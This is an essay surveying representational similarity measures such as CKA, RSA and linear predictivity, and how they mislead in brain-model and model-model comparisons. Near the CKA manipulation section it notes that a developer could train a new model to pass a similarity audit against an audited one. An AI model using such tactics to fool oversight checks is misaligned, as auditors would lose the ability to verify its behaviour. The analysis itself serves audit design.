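In *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the goal of maximizing neural predictivity is as much a problem as the method. They start from a case in which the best-fitting models contradicted key properties of the neural circuit. They think the scores largely reflect what suits linear regression. In their view, the field has no agreed definition of a good model, so it adopted neural predictivity as a stand-in and then overfitted to it. They see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

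High effective dimensionality, meaning that a layer's activity varies substantially in many directions, might suit regression. It gives the regression more directions to combine, whether or not the brain uses anything similar. If this alone produced high scores, a ranking meant to measure brain-likeness would instead measure effective dimensionality.

Feather and colleagues reply that the evidence does not support so simple an account. A basic recurrent network predicts neurons in the rodent entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation, very well despite its low effective dimensionality. They also note that scores have leveled off or even fallen as researchers tried new models, which would be surprising if the benchmark were easy to game. The 2019 Brain-Score work had tested a cruder version of the concern by comparing the number of units in each layer with its scores. It found no significant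 relation for IT and a modest one for V4.

These replies are evidence against dimensionality as a complete explanation. They give less support to the claim that a high score identifies a mechanism, because scores level off at nearly the same value for very different designs, as Han and colleagues found.

### Sentence length and word position

Critics have identified much of what the scores measure for language models. GPT2-XL reached its 100% on scans of people reading passages of three or four sentences. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighbors from its own passage in the fitting set. Brain scans taken close together in time tend to resemble each other whatever the person is reading, so a model could score well just by identifying which passage a sentence came from.

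Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that contained no linguistic information and only gave similar codes to sentences from the same passage and unrelated codes to sentences from different passages. With random train-test splits, these features beat GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. When the researchers instead kept each passage entirely within the training or test set, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers roughly reversed, with the middle layers going from the worst predictors to the best.

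Earlier researchers had also noticed that untrained language models, with random weights, predicted brain activity surprisingly well. Some took this to mean that the transformer design is itself brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues showed that two numbers, a sentence's length and its position in the passage, accounted for 98% and 100% of what the untrained GPT2-XL explained. Length gets into the representation because the network's first nonlinear step makes activations positive on average, so summing them across words gives a larger total for a longer sentence.

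For the trained model, they added increasingly complex features and measured how much of its explained variance each set could account for.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus word meanings, ignoring context | 81% | 90% |
| Plus the sense each word has in context | 86% | 93% |
| Plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

The table shows that the match on this dataset needs little of the contextual processing that a transformer adds to the meanings of individual words. It does not show that the match is spurious, because word meanings are part of language. On a second dataset, recorded from electrodes on the brain's surface, word position alone accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained. On a third, the model did no better than chance. None of the three datasets has much data per person, and Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge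 that complex features might matter more in datasets that do.

The same group reached similar conclusions in a survey of more models and datasets, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2025). They found that positional signals and word rate rivaled trained models as predictors of brain activity, though they add that many studies avoid these pitfalls.

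There is also evidence that the match between models and brains is partly real. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations persist after dimensionality reduction and are specific to models trained on human language, which position alone would not obviously explain. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models significantly predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But neither a model's surprisal for each word nor the compression of its representations reproduced how scores varied across layers. The paper concludes that the match is more robust than researchers had thought but less informative about shared computation, and suggests that it may mostly reflect stable word meanings.

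The most negative result comes from *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026). Jia required a model to beat strong controls, such as its own features shifted in time so that they no longer matched the words. The model also had to reproduce patterns across brain areas, lose accuracy selectively when Jia removed a candidate mechanism from its features, and approach the level at which brain recordings agree with one another. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. A simulated model with the right signal planted in it did pass, so the test could in principle give a positive result.

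But Jia's result is weaker evidence about models with high brain scores than it may appear. Only 35 of the 414 predictive comparisons had a positive correlation with the brain, so few had a substantial score to explain away. And in one of the two datasets where Jia replaced the model with recordings from another brain, those recordings also failed the pattern test.

### Training toward and away from the brain

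An intervention can test whether matching the brain makes any difference to the model. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained small language models to resemble brain scans and then asked how much of the resemblance had to do with brains. The scans came from the same 627-sentence reading dataset. Rahbar fine-tuned three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on those sentences, with an added reward for high CKA between one layer and the brain responses.

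In the smallest model, the CKA score rose from 0.095 to 0.337. Two halves of the human participants scored about 0.54 against each other, so the model seemed to have made much of the possible improvement. Rahbar then trained other copies toward broken targets, either pairing each sentence with the brain response to a different one or replacing the responses with random noise. Both kinds of copy still scored about 0.31 against the real brain data. Across the three model sizes, copies trained toward broken targets reached 83 to 92% of the score achieved with real targets. The remaining difference of 0.03 to 0.07 was reliably above zero but small.

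Part of the explanation is that Rahbar had compressed the brain data to 128 dimensions. Two unrelated patterns that each fill k of n possible dimensions overlap by about k/n, and 128/627 is 0.204. The shuffled brain data also scored 0.204 against the real data, with no language model involved. At 256 dimensions the figure was 0.41. Rahbar recommends calculating this baseline before training anything, but warns that it applies to comparisons between two such targets and cannot simply be subtracted from a model's score.

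Rahbar measured CKA on the same sentences used for training. Ordinary linear predictivity is partly protected against this failure, because a regression fitted to shuffled responses should predict held-out responses no better than chance. The 83 to 92% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much of a typical Brain-Score result is spurious.

The training toward real brain data also did not help the models with language. On a test of English grammar, the smallest model scored 74.5% with it and 74.1% without it, a difference well within chance. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) did the opposite, training models to predict brain activity poorly while keeping their ability to model the same text. These models lost linguistic competence, especially in meaning and syntax, and the paper concludes that a match with the brain is necessary for such competence.

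The two findings are compatible. If the features that predict brain activity include word meanings, removing those features should damage a model, but training it on more brain data would add little new information. On that reading, the second experiment shows that models need some of the information that brain activity also carries. It doesn't show whether models and brains process that information in the same way.

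### Brains as the standard

Feather and colleagues accept that a score alone has no clear meaning and propose a stricter standard, the NeuroAI Turing Test. A model passes if it resembles individual brains as closely as those brains resemble one another. The researcher measures the distance between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal, then tests statistically whether the model's distances are systematically larger. If they are not, the model passes for that measure and dataset. A model of a whole organism must also match its behavior.

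By this standard, models do well on standard recordings from monkey IT and mouse visual cortex, where they reach about 90% of the level at which animals predict each other. They fall well short for hearing, for language, and for an area of the monkey's frontal cortex. Feather and colleagues see the high scores as a reason to collect harder data. Noisy recordings or a small number of animals make brains seem less alike than they are, which lowers the score a model needs to pass. They regard this as a limitation of the datasets, not of the test, but a model can still pass because the data are limited.

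Höfling and colleagues applied the standard to 47 vision models, using scans of 10 people watching about 1,100 three-second videos. Under linear predictivity, the best models matched or surpassed the brain-to-brain level in almost every visual area. The test therefore could not distinguish among these models, even though they differed in design, training data and objective.

They then added a further requirement. One person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well, V2 somewhat less well, and so on, which gives each area a characteristic profile of scores across all the areas. These profiles were very consistent from person to person. A good model of V1 should have V1's profile, but every model fell short of the brains' agreement with one another. Models from the V-JEPA 2 family, which learn from video and had the highest scores overall, often had poor profiles. Under linear predictivity they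 predicted V1 and much later areas about equally well, which a real V1 should not do, since later areas respond to more complex features. Höfling and colleagues conclude that such models may be good tools for predicting the brain without being good accounts of how it computes. (They ran their main profile analysis with RSA, because linear predictivity had already reached its limit.)

Another response is to change the map. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the strictest family of maps that still predicts one animal's brain responses from another's as accurately as possible. Maps from the same family are then used to predict brain responses from models and model responses from brains. Matching single neurons is too strict to identify the same area in two animals, while a very flexible map makes different areas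 look alike.

To find the right family of maps, Thobani and colleagues trained copies of one network from different starting weights and treated them as a population of animals. Linear maps between the copies worked only moderately well at the middle layers. The cause was the activation function, the nonlinear rule that each unit applies to its summed input. The copies were close to linear translations of one another before that step, less so after it, and close again at the next layer's sums. The team then built a map that undoes the function, applies a linear translation and reapplies the function. It predicted the other copies better than plain regression did and was also better at telling layers apart. The activation function may partly explain why one AlexNet predicts another so poorly.

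An approximate version of the map also improved predictions between mice, but not between people, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse. Running the regression in both directions had a larger effect. Regression from model to brain had not distinguished a network with a brain-like spatial layout from ordinary networks, but the brain data predicted the spatially organized network's units noticeably better than the ordinary networks' units. This suggests that the ordinary networks contained features the brain lacks.

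### When the target is another AI model

Several of these difficulties disappear when the target is a second AI model. A network normally gives the same activations for the same input every time, so the noise ceiling is 1 and scores don't need to be divided by it. Researchers can record every unit, run millions of inputs, and fit maps in both directions. They can also compare the units' summed inputs before the activation function, which is hard to do in a brain.

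Removing the noise does not ensure that the right model scores highest, though. Han and colleagues had noise-free targets, and regression still gave the wrong design a higher score at some layers. Confounds in language data also remain, because any two language models are likely to encode sentence length, word position and word identity, and this alone would let each partly predict the other. A fair test would hold out whole documents and report how much the model's activations improve prediction beyond these simple features.

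Researchers can set a counterpart to the brain-to-brain standard by training several copies of a model from different starting weights and measuring how well they predict one another, as Thobani and colleagues did. By that measure, a different model that predicts the copies equally well is as similar to them as they are to each other. Few people could afford to do this with a frontier model. An audited model and its fine-tuned successor need a different baseline, because they start from the same weights and would probably predict each other well after almost any brief training. Their score would be more informative if compared with the scores of other fine-tuned versions, including some with known changes in behavior.

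An auditor should also check the scores of individual units, since the median can miss a change in a few of them. Suppose 20 of a layer's 4,000 units carry the signal that makes the old model refuse dangerous requests, and the new version has lost that signal. The median correlation would hardly change if the other 3,980 units were as predictable as before. But linear predictivity scores each unit separately, so an auditor who predicts the old model's units from the new model's can list those with the worst scores and examine what they respond to.

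## When a similarity score is high: chance levels and disagreement between measures

A similarity measure's chance level is the score it gives to unrelated representations of the same size. For uncorrected CKA, the chance level depends on the number of inputs and the width of the layers (how many units they have), and it can be almost anything between 0 and 1. For example, with a probe set of 1,000 inputs, two layers of 1,500 units each, filled with unrelated random numbers, would have a linear CKA of about 0.6, so a score of 0.6 between two layers of that size is not evidence of substantial agreement.

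### Why wide layers score high

Suppose two layers each have d units, and every activation is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA's numerator is a sum over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. Each term is the pair's inner product in one layer times its inner product in the other. When the two inputs are different, each inner product is as likely to be negative as positive, so these terms tend to cancel. When an input is paired with itself, each inner product is a sum of d squares, which is about d, so the term is positive and about d². With n inputs, these terms bring the numerator to about nd².

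The denominator compares each layer with itself, so every term is a square and nothing cancels. The n inputs paired with themselves contribute about d² each. The roughly n² pairings of different inputs contribute about d each, which is the average square of their inner product. The total is nd² + n²d, or nd(n + d), and therefore

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

The chance level for raw CKA is 0.5 when both layers have as many units as there are inputs, and 0.89 when they have eight times as many. For layers of different widths, Murphy and colleagues give a formula that amounts to multiplying the chance levels for the two widths and taking the square root. With 1,024 inputs, a vision model's layer of 768 units and a language model's layer of 4,096 units would score about 0.59 by chance, or 0.62 if the language model's layer had 8,192 units. Raw CKA therefore tends to rise with model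 size even if bigger models have no more in common than smaller ones.

In real layers the units are correlated, which lowers the chance level. The formula still holds approximately if d is the layer's effective dimensionality instead of its number of units. With 1,024 inputs, a layer of 4,096 units whose variance lies in the equivalent of 50 directions has a chance level of about 0.05, while using the number of units as d would give 0.8. A researcher therefore has to measure the chance level, because it can't be calculated from the number of units alone.

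Adding inputs lowers the chance level. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA scores between vision models stabilized once the probe set had 10,000 images. A version of CKA that emphasizes small distances needed 30,000. Many comparisons use far fewer. Network width may also have influenced some early results. Kornblith and colleagues reported that the similarity between separately trained networks approached 1 as their layers got wider. Wide networks may well learn more similar representations, but the chance level of uncorrected CKA also rises with width, so the trend in raw scores isn't enough to show that they do.

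Mutual nearest neighbors has a much lower chance level. If each of n inputs has k neighbors in each system and the two lists are unrelated, the expected fraction of shared neighbors is k/(n − 1), regardless of width. With 10 neighbors and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01. Gröger and colleagues point out that researchers can keep k fixed across a study, whereas each model has its own width. Procrustes distance uses the whole geometry, as CKA does, and has the same problem with width.

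### The best of many layers

Researchers seldom know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. A model with 12 layers and a model with 32 give 384 pairs. If chance scores varied independently from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 384 would typically exceed the average by about 0.06. For two models with two layers each, the best of the four pairs would exceed the average by only about 0.02.

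The best score tends to rise with depth, even though neighboring layers resemble each other and this reduces the effective number of comparisons. Gröger and colleagues simulated models made of pure noise and found higher maximum scores for models with 128 layers than for models with 2. Deeper models are usually also wider, so a large model has a higher chance score for each pair of layers and more pairs to pick the best from.

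### Removing the chance level

Pairing each input with itself causes the inflation, so debiased CKA leaves those terms out and makes small adjustments for the centering. It averages close to zero for unrelated layers and can be slightly negative. Kornblith and colleagues added it to a later version of their 2019 paper, but Murphy and colleagues found that publications continued to use uncorrected CKA.

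Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the difference by comparing two vision networks with fMRI scans of three people who had looked at 720 images. Uncorrected CKA was high even when they replaced the brain data with random numbers or shuffled the responses so that they no longer matched the images. The correct order scored only slightly higher than the shuffled one. Debiased CKA was about zero for the random and shuffled data and slightly positive for the correct order. With magnetic recordings made outside the head, the correct order scored no higher than the shuffled one, and debiased CKA showed no similarity. The uncorrected scores alone would have suggested a match for both kinds of recording.

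The shuffling control works for any measure, and Gröger and colleagues turn it into a general correction. They leave each layer's activations as they are but shuffle which input in one model goes with which input in the other, then compute the score again. Shuffling preserves the widths, the variances and the correlations among units, so the new score reflects only what these produce by themselves. After 200 or so shuffles, they find the threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and treat it as the new zero:

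calibrated score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold become 0, and a perfect score remains 1. With a threshold of 0.62, a raw CKA of 0.70 becomes 0.21.

If a researcher reports the highest score among many layer pairs, the shuffling has to repeat that selection. For each shuffle, Gröger and colleagues reorder every layer of one model in the same way, recompute the scores for all the pairs, and record the highest. They then set the threshold from these highest scores. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best still leaves the result somewhat inflated.

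The method assumes that, if the models were unrelated, any matching of inputs would be as likely as any other. That fails when inputs come in groups, such as sentences from the same passage or frames from the same video, and the researcher then has to restrict the shuffles to preserve the groups. Xiong and colleagues raise a separate objection, which is that moving the zero point does not remove the error that comes from testing only a sample of inputs and units. (The objection has less force for AI models than for brains, because researchers can record every unit and add inputs cheaply.)

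A score above the threshold is also weak evidence of anything in particular. It shows only that the two models have something in common on the probe set. Two language models could score above the threshold even if all they shared was a representation of sentence length.

### Do models converge as they grow?

The effect of calibration is clearest in the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, regardless of their design or whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things people see are like shadows of a deeper reality. A photograph and its caption would be two shadows of the same thing. Huh and colleagues reported that vision and language models became more similar as the models improved,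 on measures of both overall geometry and shared neighbors.

More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, so chance alone could produce a similar trend. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs), using the original 1,024 captioned images. Layer widths ranged from about one-fifth to eight times the number of inputs. As in the original work, they took the best score over all layer pairs.

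Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and language model capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mutual nearest neighbors it stayed near 0.85. The 204 pairs reuse the same 12 language models, so the remaining correlation of 0.45 for CKA is based on far fewer than 204 independent cases. Gröger and colleagues see no systematic rise with size in the calibrated CKA scores.

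They also tried a version of CKA that depends mainly on the distances between nearby inputs, and found no agreement after calibration. Apparently, the same inputs are neighbors in different models, but the distances between those neighbors differ. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which capable models converge on shared neighborhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since shared geometry implies shared neighborhoods but not the reverse. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with models trained on video, provided that the video models were large enough.

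*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two differences. Mutual nearest neighbors is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain the contrast between the two measures. Separating these differences required a measure that covers the whole probe set but ignores exact distances.

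They chose the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs into one network. For 1,024 inputs, it has 1,023 links. Two models agree more when their trees share more links, regardless of how long those links are. On the same 204 pairs, after the same kind of calibration, this overlap generally rose with model size, much as neighbor agreement did. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.968.

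You et al. then gave less credit for shared links whose lengths differed. Under the mildest penalty, the neighbor measure kept 86% of its original score and the tree measure kept 83%. Under a penalty ten times as strict, they kept 39% and 35%, and under one a hundred times as strict as the mildest, they kept about 6% each. Stricter penalties were bound to lower the scores, but they also flattened the rise with capability for both measures, which is more informative. The researchers conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

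The evidence for "globally" is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree links every input to its nearest neighbor. With 1,024 inputs, that takes at least 512 links, so at least half of the tree is local by construction, which probably accounts for some of the 0.968. The tree also captures only one form of global structure, as You and colleagues acknowledge.

Scores under strict penalties may also understate how well the distances agree. We would expect roughly these percentages if the lengths of shared links differed by about 17% on average. Two models could differ by that much and still have broadly similar geometry.

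Both studies therefore support part of the 2024 claim. Better vision and language models agree more about which inputs are neighbors, but much of the rise in raw CKA came from model size. Agreement about neighbors is also a weak requirement, which networks B and C in the colored-shapes example met fully.

### How far the measures agree

Removing the chance level does not make the measures interchangeable. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models using a range of common measures. Each measure produced a table of how similar each pair of models was, and the correlation between tables from different measures averaged 0.58. They also made tables from the models' behavior, such as which images each model got wrong. The correlation between tables from different ways of scoring behavior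 averaged 0.85.

The disagreement also affects comparisons between models and brains. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) compared recurrent networks with recordings from two areas of the monkey brain. The monkeys had to attend to either the color or the motion of a display and ignore the other, and the networks had learned similar tasks. CKA, Procrustes and regression disagreed about which networks were most like the brain, and about whether most of the networks beat simple baselines made from altered copies of the recordings.

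Similarity measures can agree much more closely when the things being compared differ greatly. For example, the brain map in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* hardly changed between RSA and CKA. The choice of measure matters more when a researcher ranks models that are fairly similar.

There is also no general threshold for a high enough score. While adjusting the synthetic data described in the previous section, Cloos and colleagues noted the score at which a linear readout could recover about 90% of the recording's task information from the synthetic data. For one recording, this score ranged from less than 0.5 on some measures to almost 1 on others. It also varied between recordings on the same measure. A Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough for one monkey recording, while more than 0.8 was required for another.

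Cloos and colleagues also adjusted data to target scores on two measures at once, to see which combinations were possible. On the recording they used, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but data could have a high CKA score and a low Procrustes score. As the CKA score rose, the adjusted data reproduced the recording's weaker components only when the score was close to its maximum. Raising the Procrustes score reproduced them much sooner. If a researcher has only a high CKA score, checking with Procrustes could reveal missing information that the CKA score did not reflect.

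### Testing the scores against behavior

If the measures disagree, choosing which to trust requires evidence from outside them, such as what the networks can do. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt propose in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) that a good measure should respond to changes that affect a network's abilities and ignore changes that don't. They tested CKA, Procrustes distance and a weighted form of CCA, mostly on versions of BERT, an early language model.

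The first test compared copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights. Such copies behave much alike, so a measure should find their corresponding layers similar. Weighted CCA failed because it rated the seventh layers of two copies as less similar to each other than the seventh layer of one copy was to any other layer in the same copy. CKA did best, and Procrustes distance was in between.

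In the next test, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the representation in BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest, and tracked how well a linear readout could tell whether a sentence was positive or negative. They checked how many components they had to delete before each measure detected a change larger than the ordinary difference between two copies with different starting weights. CKA did so only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the readout's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance did so at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and weighted CCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

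CKA was insensitive to the differences between copies, as it should be, but it also missed the damage, while weighted CCA detected both. For a more systematic comparison, Ding and colleagues collected large sets of representations, took the most accurate one in each set as a reference, and checked whether representations that a measure placed farther from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models.

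| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer | Positive or negative sentences | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Starting weights and deleted components | Positive or negative sentences | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run | Sentences that defeat a word-matching shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
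| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row gives some support for the measures. Ding and colleagues used 100 copies of BERT that were about equally accurate on ordinary test sentences. On trick sentences, where matching words between two sentences gives the wrong answer, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Similarity scores computed from only the ordinary sentences still gave some indication of which copies would behave differently on the trick ones.

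The correlations in the last two rows are close to zero. The results for image classifiers on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images were no better, at 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models in these sets may have differed too little in accuracy for a measure to detect. This is a fair defense, but an auditor may care about differences that small.

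Bo and colleagues repeated the comparison with more measures and examined behavior more closely. They fitted linear readouts to 19 vision models on 20 sets of images, and compared the models' individual decisions as well as their overall accuracy. They then correlated each measure's table of similarities between models with the table for behavior.

| Measure | Correlation with similarity in behavior |
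|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity, the standard measure in brain benchmarks, performs poorly. Bo and colleagues attribute this to its flexibility, noting that a trained network can predict the activations of an untrained one quite well. However, their 19 models included untrained versions of several networks, which behave very differently from trained ones. Any measure that separates trained from untrained networks would get much of its correlation from that difference alone. Procrustes separated the two groups by an average of 3.73 standard deviations, and linear predictivity by only 0.55.

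CKA and Procrustes may look so much better here than in the last rows of Ding and colleagues' table because telling a trained network from an untrained one is easier than telling apart two trained copies that fail on different inputs. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only coarse distinctions. Comparing an audited model with its fine-tuned successor is closer to the harder task, so the 0.70 is a poor guide to how well Procrustes would work there.

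In both studies, much of the evidence about behavior came from readouts that the researchers had fitted, which may differ from the networks' own. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with a more direct test, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checks whether the combination still works. It found CKA's values harder to interpret than the test's results. The two could also differ considerably when the comparison used inputs designed to look the same to the first network.

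### Changing the score and keeping the function

Ding and colleagues found that a network can lose abilities without much change in CKA. Conversely, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving some of the points in a representation can lower CKA drastically without changing the network's outputs.

One test of CKA copies a representation and shifts the copy's activations for a subset of inputs, all by the same amount in the same direction. As the shift grows, the variance it creates dominates the copy, so CKA mostly compares the original with that shift. The next layer still receives the same signals as before if its weights are zero along that direction.

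Moving a single input can bring CKA close to zero. Suppose a probe set has 10,000 inputs and the representation has an effective dimensionality of 100. If one typical input moves very far from the rest in one of the two copies, Davari and colleagues' formula gives a CKA of about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs haven't moved relative to one another. Networks A and B are a milder case. B's stronger shape unit moves all the circles away from all the squares, which lowers CKA even though the same line still divides them.

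Davari and colleagues also trained networks to have high or low CKA scores while keeping their outputs nearly the same. Klabunde and colleagues report that researchers could set the scores of several layers to values chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the networks' function.

CKA can mislead researchers even when a network wasn't built to fool it, because a few unusual inputs can dominate the score. A 2021 study of very wide and very deep networks found high CKA scores between many of their later layers, which appeared as a bright block in charts of the scores. A 2022 follow-up traced the block to a few inputs with similar characteristics, whose activations dominated the score. Researchers can check for this by removing the inputs with the largest activations and recomputing the score.

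Deliberate manipulation of similarity scores matters more for AI safety than for neuroscience, because nobody trains a brain to raise its CKA score. If a developer had to show that a new model was highly similar to an audited one before releasing it, the developer could train the model to score well, and Davari and colleagues' results suggest this would not be hard.

### Combining measures

Each measure misses something, so it makes sense to use several. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) first tested how well single measures sort 35 vision models into families. Models in a family shared the same kind of design and training, and all 35 had learned from the same images. The researchers rated each measure by taking the gap between the average similarity within families and the average between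 families, then dividing it by the typical spread of the scores.

| Measure | Separation between families |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
| Weighted CCA | 1.55 |
| All measures fused | 12.42 |

To fuse the measures, Wu and colleagues turned each measure's table into a graph, with stronger links between more similar models. They then repeatedly updated each graph using the average of the others, which strengthened links that several measures supported and tended to weaken links that appeared in only one. Simply averaging the tables worked much less well. In the fused graph, models trained without labels grouped together across different designs. For instance, convolutional networks trained without labels were closer to transformers trained without labels than to convolutional networks trained with labels.

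Some of the jump from 3.95 to 12.42 probably comes from the fusion procedure, which strengthens links between models that share neighbors and so sharpens existing clusters. The fused score also depends on the other models in the collection, so an auditor with only an old model and a new one would have no network to fuse. Wu and colleagues recommend fusion for finding broad groupings, but say researchers still need the individual measures to learn which properties two models share.

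The best measure also depends on the goal, since RSA did best at sorting models by family and Procrustes did best at predicting what they do. Bo and colleagues found that convolutional networks and transformers behaved much alike, and no measure of behavior separated them by more than 0.61 standard deviations on average. A measure that reliably tells the two designs apart is therefore detecting differences that hardly affect behavior on those tests. Such a measure is useful for working out how a model was built or trained, but an auditor who wants to know whether a new model will behave like the old one could mistake these differences for a warning.

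## Similar geometry from different features

Two systems can score well above chance on several similarity measures even though they respond to different features of the inputs. Suppose one system responds only to how glossy an object is and another only to its overall shape, and the probe set contains balloons, light bulbs and dogs. Balloons and light bulbs are glossy and round, while dogs are neither. Both systems therefore place the balloons near the light bulbs and the dogs far from both, and RSA gives a high score. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call features that line up in this way second-order confounds.

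An ordinary confound only has to predict the category. If every photograph of a boat has blue in it, a network can recognize boats by detecting blue. A second-order confound also has to reproduce the distances between categories, so that categories close together on one feature are close together on the other. Dujmović and colleagues ran four studies to find out how easily a confound can meet this stricter condition.

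In the first study, each object is a point on a plane, with one coordinate for each of two measured features. One system measures how alike two objects are by the straight-line distance between their points, and the other by the angle between the points as seen from the origin. In one probe set, birds and bicycles form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centers are 9.9 units and about 76 degrees apart, so both systems separate the clusters, and their tables correlate strongly. In another probe set, dogs and airplanes form clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centers are also 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, so the system that uses angles hardly separates them, and the correlation is low.

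Dujmović and colleagues use this case to define two effects. A mimic effect occurs when systems that transform their inputs in very different ways end up with similar geometries. A modulation effect occurs when the score for the same two systems changes with the choice of inputs.

Statistics can partly address the modulation effect. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) describes methods that resample the inputs as well as the subjects, which shows how much a conclusion would vary with new inputs of the same kind. But if the inputs are all birds and bicycles, resampling them can't show whether dogs and airplanes would give a different answer.

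### Networks that relied on one pixel

In the next study, Dujmović and colleagues trained a convolutional network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained other copies on the same photographs with one pixel added to each. The pixel's position depended on the category, so one position marked "ship" and another marked "cat." These copies learned to use the pixel alone. They classified the altered photographs perfectly but fell to about chance when the pixel was missing. The normal network was equally accurate with or without it.

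For some copies, the researchers positioned the pixels so that the distances between them had a correlation above 0.9 with the normal network's distances between categories. If the normal network placed cats near dogs, the cat pixel went near the dog pixel. On marked photographs, these copies scored about as high against the normal network as two normally trained networks score against each other. Copies with unrelated or reversed positions scored much lower. This rules out the possibility that all the networks had learned the same representation and differed only in their readouts, because then the positions would not have mattered.

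The test used only the five most typical photographs from each category, which favored high scores by giving differences between categories more influence than differences within them. A network that responds only to ten pixel positions already has little variation within categories.

The same approach worked with a brain as the target. Dujmović and colleagues used recordings from area IT in two monkeys that had viewed pictures from eight categories. They added a small patch to each picture, positioned so that the distances between patches matched the distances between the monkeys' neural responses to the categories. The monkeys had seen the pictures without patches. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The main comparison used only the 28 distances between categories, but a comparison of all 3,200 pictures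 gave similar results.

These results required copying the target's geometry into the pixel positions, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. The last study therefore used only the way categories nest inside one another. The researchers took pictures from Kriegeskorte and colleagues' study of monkeys and people and placed the pixels by hand. They put pixels for living things closer to each other than to pixels for objects, and pixels for faces closer to each other than to pixels for bodies. Networks that learned to use these pixels matched human IT as well as a normally trained network did, while networks given randomly placed pixels scored much lower.

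Any feature that follows the same hierarchy could have this effect. Cats and dogs are more like each other than like ships in texture and color as well as shape. A network that relied on texture could therefore have much the same geometry as a brain that relied on shape. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences about mechanism from RSA are likely, not just possible. Their evidence doesn't quite show that such mistakes are likely, because they planted the confounds themselves. They acknowledge that they haven't shown such confounds explain any published result.

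### What the careful claim covers

Defenders of RSA can reply that careful users claim only that two systems have similar geometry. Dujmović and colleagues accept that many authors use "similar representations" as shorthand for this. The narrower claim is still informative. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that the distances capture the information available to any linear readout, provided that researchers have evened out the noise. A linear readout of either the pixel network or the normal one could tell cats from ships in marked photographs, but only a readout of the normal network could do so without the pixel. Even the careful claim therefore holds only for inputs like those in the probe set.

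The careful claim also leaves open how the units are organized. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and used an extra training objective to change how the units clustered, in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores did not change significantly, but the networks differed in how well they handled unfamiliar inputs.

### Removing a confound

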